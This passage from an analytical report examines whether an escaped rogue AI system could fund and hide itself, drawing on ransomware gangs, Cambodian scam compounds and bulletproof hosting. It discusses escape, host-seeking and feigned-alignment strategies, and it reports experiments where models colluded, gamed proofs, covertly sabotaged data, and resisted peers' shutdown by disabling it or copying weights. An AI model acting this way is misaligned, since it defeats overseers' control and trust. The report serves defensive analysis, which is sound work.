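| Price multiple falls from 1.5 to 1.2 | 9.9% |
| All of these together | 15.8% |

With all the changes, the operator grows slightly faster than the legal firm did. The host could charge about 27% of the operator's income for protection before the operator would do just as well in hiding.

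A safe haven protects only the people and equipment inside it. Foreign police took over LockBit's websites even though they could not reach most of the people running them. A ransomware gang can survive this because its members keep their skills and contacts. A rogue AI system would need the haven to shelter the machines it runs on, which is a much larger favour than sheltering people.

### Russia and the ransomware gangs

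Russia rarely punishes ransomware gangs that attack foreigners. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, an American company that tracks hackers, describes a range of relationships between these gangs and the state, from direct contact with intelligence officers to a tacit understanding that nobody will interfere. According to the report, it is most likely that criminals pay the security services for protection and that the services sometimes ask for stolen data or attacks in return.

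The best evidence comes from leaked chats of the Conti gang. One senior member, known as Professor, supplied a list for Russian military intelligence to review and knew that contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. Conti also reportedly targeted people at the investigative journalism group Bellingcat for Russia's domestic security service. It is unclear whether Professor was an informant or was paying bribes to avoid arrest. Criminals may also exaggerate their connections to impress each other, and Recorded Future treats such evidence as an indication rather than proof.

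The gangs have long had an unwritten rule that affiliates must not attack Russia or other former Soviet states. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen them forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, India and Brazil. Each new exemption leaves the gangs with fewer potential victims, and they have to follow Russia's foreign policy to know which countries are off limits.

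Russia does arrest some cybercriminals. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized servers and cryptocurrency belonging to Cryptex and two related money-laundering services. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could have prepared such a large operation in a week. It infers that Russian authorities had been watching the launderers for some time and acted when foreign pressure made the launderers an embarrassment.

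Conti's leaders have fared better. European police put several of them on a most-wanted list, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against those men by the autumn of 2025. It attributes the difference to the hackers' usefulness, since they can supply intelligence while launderers only handle money. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Russian agencies also behave differently from one another. Conti members thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic but the ordinary police sided with the Americans. A criminal who pays one agency may therefore still have reason to fear another.

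### The scam compounds of Southeast Asia

Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers defraud people around the world, often through fake romances or cryptocurrency investments. Traffickers deceive many of the workers into coming and hold them there by force. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that investigators have found people from at least 80 countries and territories in the compounds.

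A site with thousands of workers is impossible to hide from its neighbours, so it needs local protection. According to Humanity Research Consultancy, each scam compound in Cambodia appears to have at least one wealthy local patron, who has a claim to the land and uses political influence to keep the police away. Some of these patrons are senior members of the ruling party. Cambodia's government denies colluding with the scammers.

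Estimates of the money involved measure different things:

| What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly income of scams in Cambodia | $12.5–19 billion |
| Yearly income of scams in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos | $50–100 billion |
| Victims' losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | $88–114 billion |

The first estimate multiplies 100,000 to 150,000 workers by $350 a day and assumes almost no days off, so its accuracy depends on those guesses. The second is a range that people often quote, according to Jacob Sims, who wrote *Policies and Patterns*, in an interview with The Signal (2026). The third comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026) compares it with an estimate of $18 billion to $38 billion for 2023, though some of the increase may reflect better counting.

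Even the lowest figure for Cambodia is about 15 times what ransomware gangs worldwide received in 2025. The compounds had the large buildings and workforces that most illegal businesses avoid, which suggests protection can remove one of the main limits on an illegal firm's size.

That protection became less reliable in 2025 and 2026, as Cambodia came under pressure from both the United States and China, according to South China Morning Post's *Hun Manet vows to make Cambodia ‘not worth staying’ for scammers* (2026). The most prominent person to lose it was Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, who had advised both Prime Minister Hun Manet and his father and predecessor, Hun Sen, according to DW. *Founder and Chairman of Prince Group Arrested* (2026), from the state news agency AKP, reports that Cambodia arrested and extradited Chen at China's request. The government also revoked his Cambodian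 citizenship, and two days after the arrest the central bank announced the liquidation of the group's bank, according to Asia Sentinel's *Chen Zhi Extradition Removes a Thorn in Beijing’s Flesh*. Hun Manet said the government had not known that Chen was a "kingpin".

Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives official figures for the wider crackdown from July 2025 to October 2026. Cambodia deported 23,760 foreigners, held 5,032 suspects for trial, revoked 18 casino licences and froze more than $300 million in bank accounts. The money in those accounts equals about nine days of the scam industry's income by the lowest estimate, although the authorities also froze other assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

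In September 2026, Hun Manet said that Cambodia had dismantled every large compound. The government had not published a full list of the sites it raided (CNA, *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness*, 2026). Mark Taylor, a former head of an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told the Associated Press that most of the large compounds had closed, but that the government had done comparatively little to break up the gangs or punish the politicians and business people who protected them (ABC News, *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds*, 2026). Sims suspects that the crackdown may partly be meant to cover up the government's own involvement. Earlier raids, in 2022, had left the best-connected owners with more of the trade.

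Whatever the government's motives, the guests have paid much more for the change of policy than their hosts.

### Hosting firms that ignore complaints

A company can offer a smaller version of a safe haven. "Bulletproof" hosting firms rent out servers and ignore complaints from victims and requests from foreign police. Ransomware gangs use these servers to host websites and store stolen files.

In November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Media Land, a Russian firm that Britain called one of the most significant of these hosts, according to Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025). They also targeted people and companies that had helped another Russian host, Aeza Group, evade earlier sanctions. One of these companies was Hypercore, which the US Treasury described as a front company, according to AP's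 *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025).

Sanctions stop lawful companies from dealing with a web host, but its servers can keep running. The cybercrime news site Krebs on Security found that European Union sanctions in May 2025 did little to stop the host Stark Industries, which changed its name and moved its assets to related companies. Arrests by a host's own government are harder to evade, and Russia has acted against executives linked to Aeza, another host.

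A rogue AI system could rent from such a firm without explaining itself. However, ransomware gangs need only ordinary servers, while an AI system needs expensive GPUs. A sanctioned firm would have trouble buying those in large numbers, and a cautious one might not want to own equipment it could lose in a raid.

### What protection costs

Nobody has measured what share of criminal income is spent on bribes in Russia or Cambodia, but a report by Humanity Research Consultancy gives a few individual prices. An honorary Cambodian title that gives access to the political elite cost an estimated $500,000 in 2024. A compound with 1,000 workers, each bringing in $350 a day, would earn that in a day and a half, but it is only an entry fee. The same report repeats a Chinese law enforcement source's allegation that a Cambodian police official demanded $100,000 to let a raid go ahead and wanted the owner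 warned first, which would mean he was selling his services to both sides.

Criminals who depend on a host also have to obey it. Conti's members spent time on intelligence work that might bring in no ransom, and bans on attacking certain countries cost gangs income. A host can raise its demands once the operator has invested too much to leave easily.

The largest cost may be the risk that the host changes its policy. Suppose the host in the earlier example takes 20% of the operator's income, and the operator still grows by about 8.3% a month. After a year, it would be 36% larger than if it had stayed in hiding. But if there were a chance of just over one in four that the host would seize everything during that year, the operator would do no better on average than in hiding. It could reduce the damage by keeping some assets elsewhere, but would then have to pay to hide them.

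### Why someone might shelter a rogue AI system

There is no known case of a government, company or wealthy individual knowingly sheltering a rogue AI system. The cases above show what human criminals can get from a host and at what price. Whether anyone would make a similar bargain with an AI is open to debate.

A government might host a rogue model because it could not afford to train one as capable itself. It could use the model for spying or theft and, if caught, blame a machine that nobody controlled. A company that had fallen behind its competitors might accept a rogue model's help with its research.

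Alexey Turchin makes the strongest claim for a powerful patron in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*. Turchin argues that an AI in hiding would lose to one that pretends to share its owner's aims and offers the owner a pact to help each other gain supreme power. Both the AI and its owner, perhaps a technology billionaire, would want to reach superintelligence before competitors do. The AI could then train openly on the owner's chips.

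The evidence on compute supports half of this argument. At the rental prices given earlier, a patron who spent $100 million a year could provide between 2,900 and 4,600 GPUs around the clock, compared with 800 for the hidden 100-machine system. A patron could also give the AI most of the advantages of legal standing.

The claim that an owner would agree to such a pact is speculative. No court could enforce it, and Turchin expects the AI to dispose of its owner, either right after the takeover or millions of years later. An owner who understood this would have to be reckless to accept. Turchin answers that the AI would pretend to be fully aligned, in which case the owner would see it as a successful product and not as a partner in a conspiracy.

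According to Turchin, the public signs of such a pact would be billionaires saying that they want superintelligence, that its risks are acceptable and that rival projects are irresponsible. But an owner with an entirely obedient AI, or none, could say the same things to attract investors, so these statements are very weak evidence.

An AI that has its owner's full approval is not rogue, but one that escaped from its developer is still rogue after it finds a new host, because the developer is entitled to control it and cannot. If the new host gained full control of it, the case would look more like the theft of a weapon.

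### Why a host might refuse or betray it

Ransomware gangs don't threaten the Russian state, but a rogue AI system might threaten its host, and the host would have more reason to fear a more useful system. Turchin suggests that if a government nationalised a powerful AI, the AI would in effect take over the government and any nuclear weapons the government had. A ruler who found that plausible would be unlikely to shelter one. The host could cut off the system's electricity, but this would give it less control over a system that had copies elsewhere.

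Other governments would also press the host to give the system up. Human cases offer some indirect evidence of how well this would work. Russia acted against Cryptex within about a week of foreign sanctions, and Cambodia handed over a former adviser to its prime minister within three months of American charges. But Russia has continued to protect more useful criminals, and North Korea has withstood sanctions since 2006. Pressure would probably work best on a host that was weak or gained little from the system. Governments might press harder over a rogue AI than over fraud because it could threaten all of them, but they might disagree about how dangerous it was.

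A host would be tempted to take the system's weights. A government that wants a hacker's skills has to keep the hacker alive and reasonably willing to help, but anyone who controls the machines an AI runs on can try to copy it. The host could then retrain the copy to be more obedient and stop paying the original. Some GPUs can encrypt a program's data to make it hard for the machine's owner to read, but this protection is weaker against someone who can take the hardware apart. Stealing the weights could also harm the host, since the copy would start with the original's goals and might only pretend to have changed.

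These reasons would not deter everyone, and a rogue system needs only one host. If each of 200 possible hosts independently had a 1% chance of agreeing, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would agree. But the system would have to find that host. If it approached them one at a time and half of those who refused reported it, it would have only about a 2% chance of finding a willing host before the first report. Its chances would be better if a willing host came looking for it, which becomes more likely once its existence is public.

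## Whether the costs shrink for capable AI systems that can copy themselves

Many of the costs human outlaws face come from human motives. They want extra pay for the risk of prison, and they inform on one another to shorten their own sentences. An AI system with many copies might avoid some of these costs. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how instances of the same model treat each other, although none involved an escaped system.

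### Whether copies work together

Copies of a model can break a rule together without agreeing to do so. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave between 2 and 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz with made-up answers. Each copy's notes contained two of the answers. The copies could write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read a page only by guessing its exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

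Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of possible cases with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Having more copies helps because a copy needs to find only one page with the answer. If each copy that knows the answer has an independent 10% chance of having posted it where another copy looks, the chance of success is 10% with one such copy and 57% with eight.

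With 128 copies, the rates ranged from 13% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 93% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. In groups of 16, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule but did so in 55% of cases without it. Two newer Claude models hardly used the wiki with or without the rule. That is encouraging, but a rogue system may be one whose training to obey has failed.

The models showed little preference for their own copies. Tan and colleagues described the other participants to some Gemma copies as "copies of you" with the same weights, and to the rest only as instances of the same agent. The first description raised collusion by 18 percentage points in groups of four, but by less than 5 in groups of 16 or more. In a separate test with three models, instances responded on average no more strongly to notes written by their own model than to notes written by another. The copies seem to have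 cooperated mainly because they made the same choices.

Believing that a partner is the same model can even reduce cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of different models played a 20-round game. In each round, both players received 10 points and could put some into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. The pair earned the most if both contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping its own points. Long and Teplica falsely told some of the models that they were playing against themselves. This lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round in pairs instructed to serve the common good, and raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 in pairs instructed to be selfish. Nearly all the differences shrank to less than a point when the researchers reworded the instructions, so the results are not a reliable basis for predicting what a rogue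 system would do.

Copies can also fight when their instructions conflict. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others, and they soon took each other for saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution.

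Copies cooperated more easily when all of them could gain. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight agents a private channel, and they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

A rogue system's copies would share the same weights, but each would also have its own instructions and history. If something in the weights made the system go rogue, every copy would inherit it. If the cause was an unusual prompt or a long chain of events, a fresh copy without that prompt or history might refuse to take part or report the others.

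### Whether copies report one another

Copies of a model sometimes report each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to tbreak, the agents had the same weights and core instructions, but each had its own mathematical persona.

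In about an hour, the agents honestly solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the statement trivially true. The system automatically put accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. Within 27 minutes, they had "solved" the other 34 problems.

Of the 100 agents, 9 cheated readily and 5 more cheated after first refusing. Another 24 objected, for example by warning other agents, complaining to the organisers or boycotting the task. The remaining 62 never noticed. Nobody had asked the agents to police each other, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

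If each copy had a 24% chance of exposing a conspiracy, a secret shared by ten copies would survive only 6% of the time. Each copy of a rogue system is probably less likely than that to expose it, since the copies might share the system's aims. The DeepMind agents also had a reason to object, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted a proof first, so the cheats were using up the supply of problems. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* finds that model families differ widely in how often they report misconduct without being asked.

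Some models protect other AI systems. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, told eight models about their past dealings with another model that faced shutdown. All eight sometimes tried to save it without being asked, by falsifying its results, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. Rates were as high as 99%.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more, but could not confirm the size of the effect. It also compared an AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. The four models it tested protected both to a similar extent, which suggests a general reluctance to harm colleagues rather than solidarity among AI systems. Still, a rogue system could benefit if an AI agent at its former developer hesitated to report it.

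### Danger and punishment

Caulkins and Reuter estimate that more than half of what users pay for cocaine compensates people for danger. Copies of an AI system could do their own hacking, bookkeeping and bargaining without being paid for danger. But when the work needs a person, such as a broker or account holder, that person still risks prison and will charge for it.

The threat of losing a machine is also much weaker than the threat of prison. The dealer in the earlier example, who wanted $500,000 to serve a prison term, would want $50,000 to take a 10% risk of one. At the rents given earlier, a rogue system that pays a month in advance for a machine with eight GPUs would spend $14,600 to $23,400. A 10% risk of losing the machine would therefore cost it about $1,500 to $2,300, less than a twentieth of what the dealer would want for the same risk of prison.

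This assumes that the captured machine does not lead defenders to any others. If the system has 99 more machines and each capture gives defenders a 5% chance of finding them all, the expected loss from a capture is about six machines instead of one. The threat matters less to a system that already expects defenders to find it.

Threats also have to be believable. The DeepMind agents' instructions warned that the organisers would detect cheating and give no credit for it, but only the flawed grader enforced this. The Next Web reports that one agent saw others cheat without consequence and reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The experiment imposed no real penalty, so it cannot show whether one would have deterred cheating.

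### When one capture exposes every copy

Having many copies protects a system less if the copies share a weakness. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 20 independent cells survived a year was 88%. If there is also a 50% chance that defenders find a method that exposes every cell, the figure falls to 44%.

Copies of an AI system make strikingly similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their own versions of a software project the same name. In another, agents were free to write a short story about any subject, and several titled it "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A rogue system's copies might likewise choose the same false names or suppliers.

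Defenders who have the same model can look for such habits in advance. The developer of an escaped model has its weights, and anyone can download an open-weight model. In the wiki experiment, Gemma's copies used one form of title 76% of the time in the first round. A defender could have learned this by running Gemma, and then watched pages with titles of that form. Investigators who capture a copy along with its memory can also read its files and, unlike with a human suspect, run it thousands of times to see how it behaves.

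Copies that make similar choices can also interfere with each other. When Anthropic asked agents to share a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Copies of a rogue system might similarly attract attention if they all approached the same cloud provider.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be the same model. A rogue system could also vary its copies' instructions or use several models. But the habits that expose copies also help them find each other. Tan and colleagues calculated that two Gemma copies would choose the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen3-8B copy would do so only 5% of the time. All 11 mixtures of these two models colluded less than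 the average of the two single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mixture. A more varied system would therefore have to work harder to coordinate, and the extra messages could expose it.

### What greater skill changes

More capable models are generally better at working in groups, though progress is uneven. Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Many of the changes that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed conflicted and were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its work accepted, though all the models produced bad games.

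Groups of agents can also find more security flaws, which a rogue system could use to take over machines. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21. The team used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computation. Defenders can run the same search and fix the flaws it finds.

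More capable AI systems deal better with liars. In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four informants, one of whom sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the lies were frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A more capable rogue system should therefore lose less money to dishonest sellers, although it still could not take them to court.

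A rogue system that kept secrets from its own copies would be less effective. Anthropic gave groups of four agents different parts of the information they needed to make a decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the best option about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A rogue system that divided itself into isolated cells might make worse decisions because its information would be split up in the same way.

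### Where an escaped AI could find income

An escaped AI system could look for work that AI companies refuse, such as cybercrime, pornography or running a cult. But it would have competitors there too, because criminals can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

A rogue AI could also do ordinary work for less than the market price. AI companies charge more than their running costs, partly to recover what they spent on training, and an escaped copy didn't pay for its training. But if it pays 1.5 times the legal price for compute and loses 30% of its income, it has to charge more than 2.1 times what a lawful company pays to run the same model to make a profit. It could undercut a company that charged three times its running costs, but not one that charged twice.

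Open-weight models make large profit margins harder to sustain, since a lawful company can run one without having paid to train it. In late 2026, the best of these models were a few months behind the leading closed ones. A stolen copy of a leading model might therefore face cheap, lawful competition within months of its escape.

A misaligned AI might also work harder for itself than it did for its developer, as some people do when they leave a job to start a business. Anthropic's *Covert Sabotage* describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced some of the data with zeros. The model let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when asked directly. This case shows that a model can withhold useful work, but not how much more it would produce when working for itself.

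Even if all these arguments are right, an escaped AI would probably have little money compared with a leading AI company. If 1,000 copies each earned $10,000 a month, the typical wage of a North Korean remote worker abroad, they would bring in $120 million a year. That is 0.6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2025.

A system operating secretly inside an AI company would not need an income. It could use GPUs meant for experiments. Taking 0.2% of a supercomputer with 450,000 chips would give it 900 chips, more than the 800 in 100 hidden eight-GPU machines. It could also try to influence how the company trained its next model, and so get a successor without paying to train one.

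### Falling behind newer models

To keep up with opponents and competitors that use newer models, an escaped copy can retrain itself or hand over to a different model.

The second option is easier because open-weight models lag only a short time behind the best models. A rogue system could download a new one every few months and never fall very far behind. But it would have to trust the new model with its money, passwords and machines. It would face much the same problem as human developers, who cannot be sure what goals a model has. The new model might even be more obedient to people, as the two newer Claude models were in the wiki experiment.

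Retraining is a smaller change, but it can also alter a model's goals. The system could test a successor before giving it any power, though this would take time and compute. If it upgraded only some of its copies, the old and new versions might coordinate badly or work against each other. A system whose only goal was simple and external, such as sending money to a particular account, could more easily check whether a successor was pursuing that goal.

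### An estimate of the rogue population

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the AI 2027 scenario, there are about 100,000 rogue AI instances in November 2026 and about 1 million in early 2027. A reply in the discussion of the scenario puts the maximum at a few million, because the more capable rogue systems would need so much compute.

The scenario assumes that the first AI able to replicate without human control appears in early 2026, and that the wave begins about six months later, when a capable enough model becomes open-weight. People then release many copies on purpose, often with cryptocurrency to get them started. By November, 70% of the instances are trying to make money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive.

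This count is broader than this report's definition of a rogue AI system. It includes systems that send their earnings to the people who launched them, and agents that governments deployed for cyberwarfare. Many of these systems are doing what their owners want.

Running many copies would also be very expensive. At the earlier estimate of $1.30 to $2.15 an hour for each copy of a very large model, 100,000 copies would cost $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion a year, more than all ransomware gangs together received in 2025. A million copies would cost at least $11 billion a year and need about 530,000 GPUs. Smaller models would be much cheaper to run but would probably earn less.

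Growing tenfold in about five months means growing 58% a month, nearly four times as fast as the legal firm in the earlier example. Rogue systems could hardly pay for that from their own profits, so people would have to keep launching new ones, or the systems would have to capture a great many machines. In October 2026, Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical, so the scenario's dates appear to have been too early.

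Individual systems could do badly even if the population were large. In the scenario, a cloud provider notices several accounts paying for a lot of compute with cryptocurrency and running programs that need unusually large amounts of memory. The provider realises that the customer may be an advanced AI, copies the weights and sells access to them. The stolen model soon replaces most of the older rogue systems.

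It is also uncertain whether uncontrolled systems would spread faster than lawful ones. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* models competition between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems. Its central estimate is that neither side has an advantage, but the range of uncertainty is wide in both directions.

### Which costs change

The following table shows how copying and greater skill would probably affect the costs of an escaped system.

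| Cost | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for danger | Vanishes for the copies' own work | Human helpers still charge for the risk of prison |
| Replacing a lost leader | Vanishes if backups survive | Another copy with the same memory can take over |
| Losing one machine | Shrinks | Other copies continue, unless the machine leads to them |
| Managing members | Shrinks | Newer models coordinate better, but copies with different instructions can still clash |
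| Skilled labour | Shrinks | Each new copy has the same skills and costs only its computing power |
| Fraud by outsiders | Shrinks slightly | Better models detect more lies, but no court will help |
| Laundering and access to banks | Stays | These depend on people and companies with legal standing |
| Obtaining compute on a large scale | Stays | Every copy needs chips, though a system inside an AI company can use its employer's |
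| Exposure through shared habits | Grows | Defenders can study one copy to find the others |
| Theft of the system itself | Grows | Whoever controls a machine may be able to copy the weights |
| Falling behind competitors | Grows | Newer models appear within months, and a successor may have different goals |

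## Whether these costs match the handicaps of defenders

Defenders have four main handicaps. They need legal authority to act and human approval for important steps, they must avoid harming bystanders, and many cannot use the strongest AI models. The difficulties that hiding, illegality and scarce resources create for a rogue AI system could offset these handicaps for some purposes but not others, because the two sides are limited in different ways.

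### Authority, approval and bystanders

A government that suspects a rogue system of using a company's network usually has no right to take over the network to investigate. Participants in *Infinite Potential*, RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, expected to rely on the network's owners for information about what the AI was doing. Officials can also have a powerful tool without clear instructions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that by mid-June 2026 the US cyberdefence agency CISA had had full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about a week but still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

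Human approval has become a bottleneck in repairing software. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would get early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of these flaws had a patch yet.

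The total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). If each took one person a day to check and repair, the work would occupy about 560 people for a year. Using AI-written patches without review would be faster, but they can introduce new flaws. An intruder needs only one working flaw and can try it without anyone's approval. Still, the delay may have done less harm than the total suggests, since a researcher at the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or the project.

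Defenders also move more slowly because they try to protect bystanders. When Anthropic announced the project, it withheld the details of most of the flaws until the makers of the affected software had fixed them. For those flaws it published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details now. A rogue system that found the same flaws could use them the same day.

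### Who may use the strongest models

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July 2026 attack as Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

In August, Schneier argued in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that such restrictions hamper defenders and barely hinder attackers. Most apply in only one country and do not affect models that people run on their own machines. Schneier estimated any American lead at a few months and noted that the Czech company Aisle had reproduced Mythos' flaw-finding results with a smaller, cheaper model and more elaborate supporting software. On this view, all attempts at control, including export controls and research pauses, are futile, and defenders need the best models available.

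The two halves of this argument weaken each other. If freely available models are nearly as good as restricted ones, defenders lose little by using them, as Hugging Face did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If restricted models are much better, withholding them also holds back criminals. Even a lead of a few months gives software makers time to repair flaws, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. After the attack, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

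Schneier's complaint is stronger when the opponent is a rogue system. Criminals usually face the same restrictions as defenders, but an escaped copy of a leading model would have its full abilities and could run without its developer's filters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar advantage, because OpenAI had switched off the usual filters for the test.

AI companies are easing the restrictions for defenders they trust. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO staff built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. But AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes.

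Defenders can also remain heavily restricted after they are approved. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three levels of access since October. In a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the filters blocked every task for users outside the programme and 46 for users at the lowest level, which is meant for defensive work. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no filters. How much this hampers defenders at the lowest level depends on how closely the test's tasks resemble their work.

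### What each handicap limits

Hiding, illegality and scarce resources mainly limit how fast and how large a rogue AI system can grow, while defenders' handicaps mainly limit how quickly they can act and what they are allowed to do.

| Handicap | Side | What it mainly limits | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Rogue system | Activity and size | Early, while it has few copies |
| High prices and lost income | Rogue system | Growth | Over months and years |
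| No legal standing | Rogue system | Large purchases and credit | When it needs more than a few machines |
| Need for legal authority | Defenders | Which machines they may enter | When the system is on other people's machines or abroad |
| Human approval | Defenders | Speed | In the first hours and days |
| Care for bystanders | Defenders | How drastic their measures can be | After the system has spread |
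| Restricted models | Defenders | Speed and quality of investigation | When a defender without access is attacked |

### The growth formula with researched values

The evidence from human outlaws gives rough ranges for the three handicaps in the earlier growth formula.

- The price multiple *m* is probably between 1 and 2.
- The share of income lost, *f*, runs from 9%, the low estimate for North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, to 31%, which combines darknet commissions and fraud with an expensive launderer.
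- The monthly loss rate *h* is the least certain. A team of North Korean remote workers kept one American client for eight years, which corresponds to a loss rate of about 1% a month. Darknet markets last about eight months on average, which corresponds to 12.5%.

A hidden operator with *m* = 1.5, *f* = 20%, *h* = 2% and the same income per machine as a legal firm would grow by 1.3% a month, compared with 15% for the legal firm. The table shows the effect of changing *m*, *f* and *h* one at a time, and then all together.

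| Value changed | Growth at the favourable end | Growth at the unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|
| Price multiple (1 or 2) | 8.0% | −2.0% |
| Income lost (9% or 31%) | 3.2% | −0.5% |
| Monthly loss rate (1% or 12.5%) | 2.3% | −9.2% |
| All three | 11.8% | −13.9% |

Laundering and fraud, higher prices, and lost machines can each turn growth into decline, but laundering and fraud matter much less than the other two. Higher prices also reduce the share of machines an operator can lose before it starts to shrink. With a fifth of its income gone, an operator can lose 10% of its machines a month if it pays the legal price, 3.3% at 1.5 times that price, and none at twice that price.

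Income can matter more than all three handicaps. The operator needs an income of 9 per machine to avoid shrinking, slightly less than the legal firm's 10. It needs only 4.8 if every handicap is at its favourable end, and 26 if they are all at their unfavourable end. Income varies far more than that between activities. Suppose the legal firm earns its 10 by renting out its machines. Mining cryptocurrency at the ratio Sysdig estimated would bring in about 0.2, so the operator would shrink even in the best case. Jobs at the wages of North Korean remote workers would bring in 60 to 100, well above the 26 it needs in the worst case, so it would grow.

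If competition from lawful AI systems pushed the operator's income down towards the legal firm's, whether the operator grew or shrank would depend mostly on what it paid for machines and how fast it lost them. Nobody has measured the loss rate for a system that rents machines under false names, so it is the number defenders most need to know. It is also the number they can most directly raise, by closing accounts faster.

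Even in the best case in the table, a hidden operator grows more slowly than an untaxed legal firm. In that case, it would grow slightly faster than a legal firm that paid a 25% tax on its profit and so grew by about 11% a month.

### How the answer depends on the aim

A rogue system whose only goals are to earn money and keep running does not need to grow. Even if its costs keep it small, it can survive as long as its income covers its rent and losses. The defenders' slowness does limited harm, because the system does little damage even if they spend months searching for it. Their problem is finding every copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Ross Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes an extreme version, a swarm of agents of modest ability that is hard to remove because it is spread across cloud servers and home devices.

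A rogue system that aims to outgrow its rivals is in the worst position. If it started with 1% of the world's compute and grew by 1.3% a month while everyone else grew by 15%, it would hold about 0.2% after a year. Delays of days or weeks hardly matter to defenders in a contest that lasts for years. For this aim, the rogue system's costs exceed the defenders' handicaps unless it finds an unusually good source of income, a powerful host or a place inside an AI company.

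The balance reverses for a system that plans a single attack, provided it already has enough compute. High prices don't hinder it much, and it no longer needs to hide once the attack begins. Speed then matters most, and defenders are slower because they need authority and approval to act. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the agents did in hours what would take a skilled human weeks. OpenAI took nine days to link the attack to its own agents.

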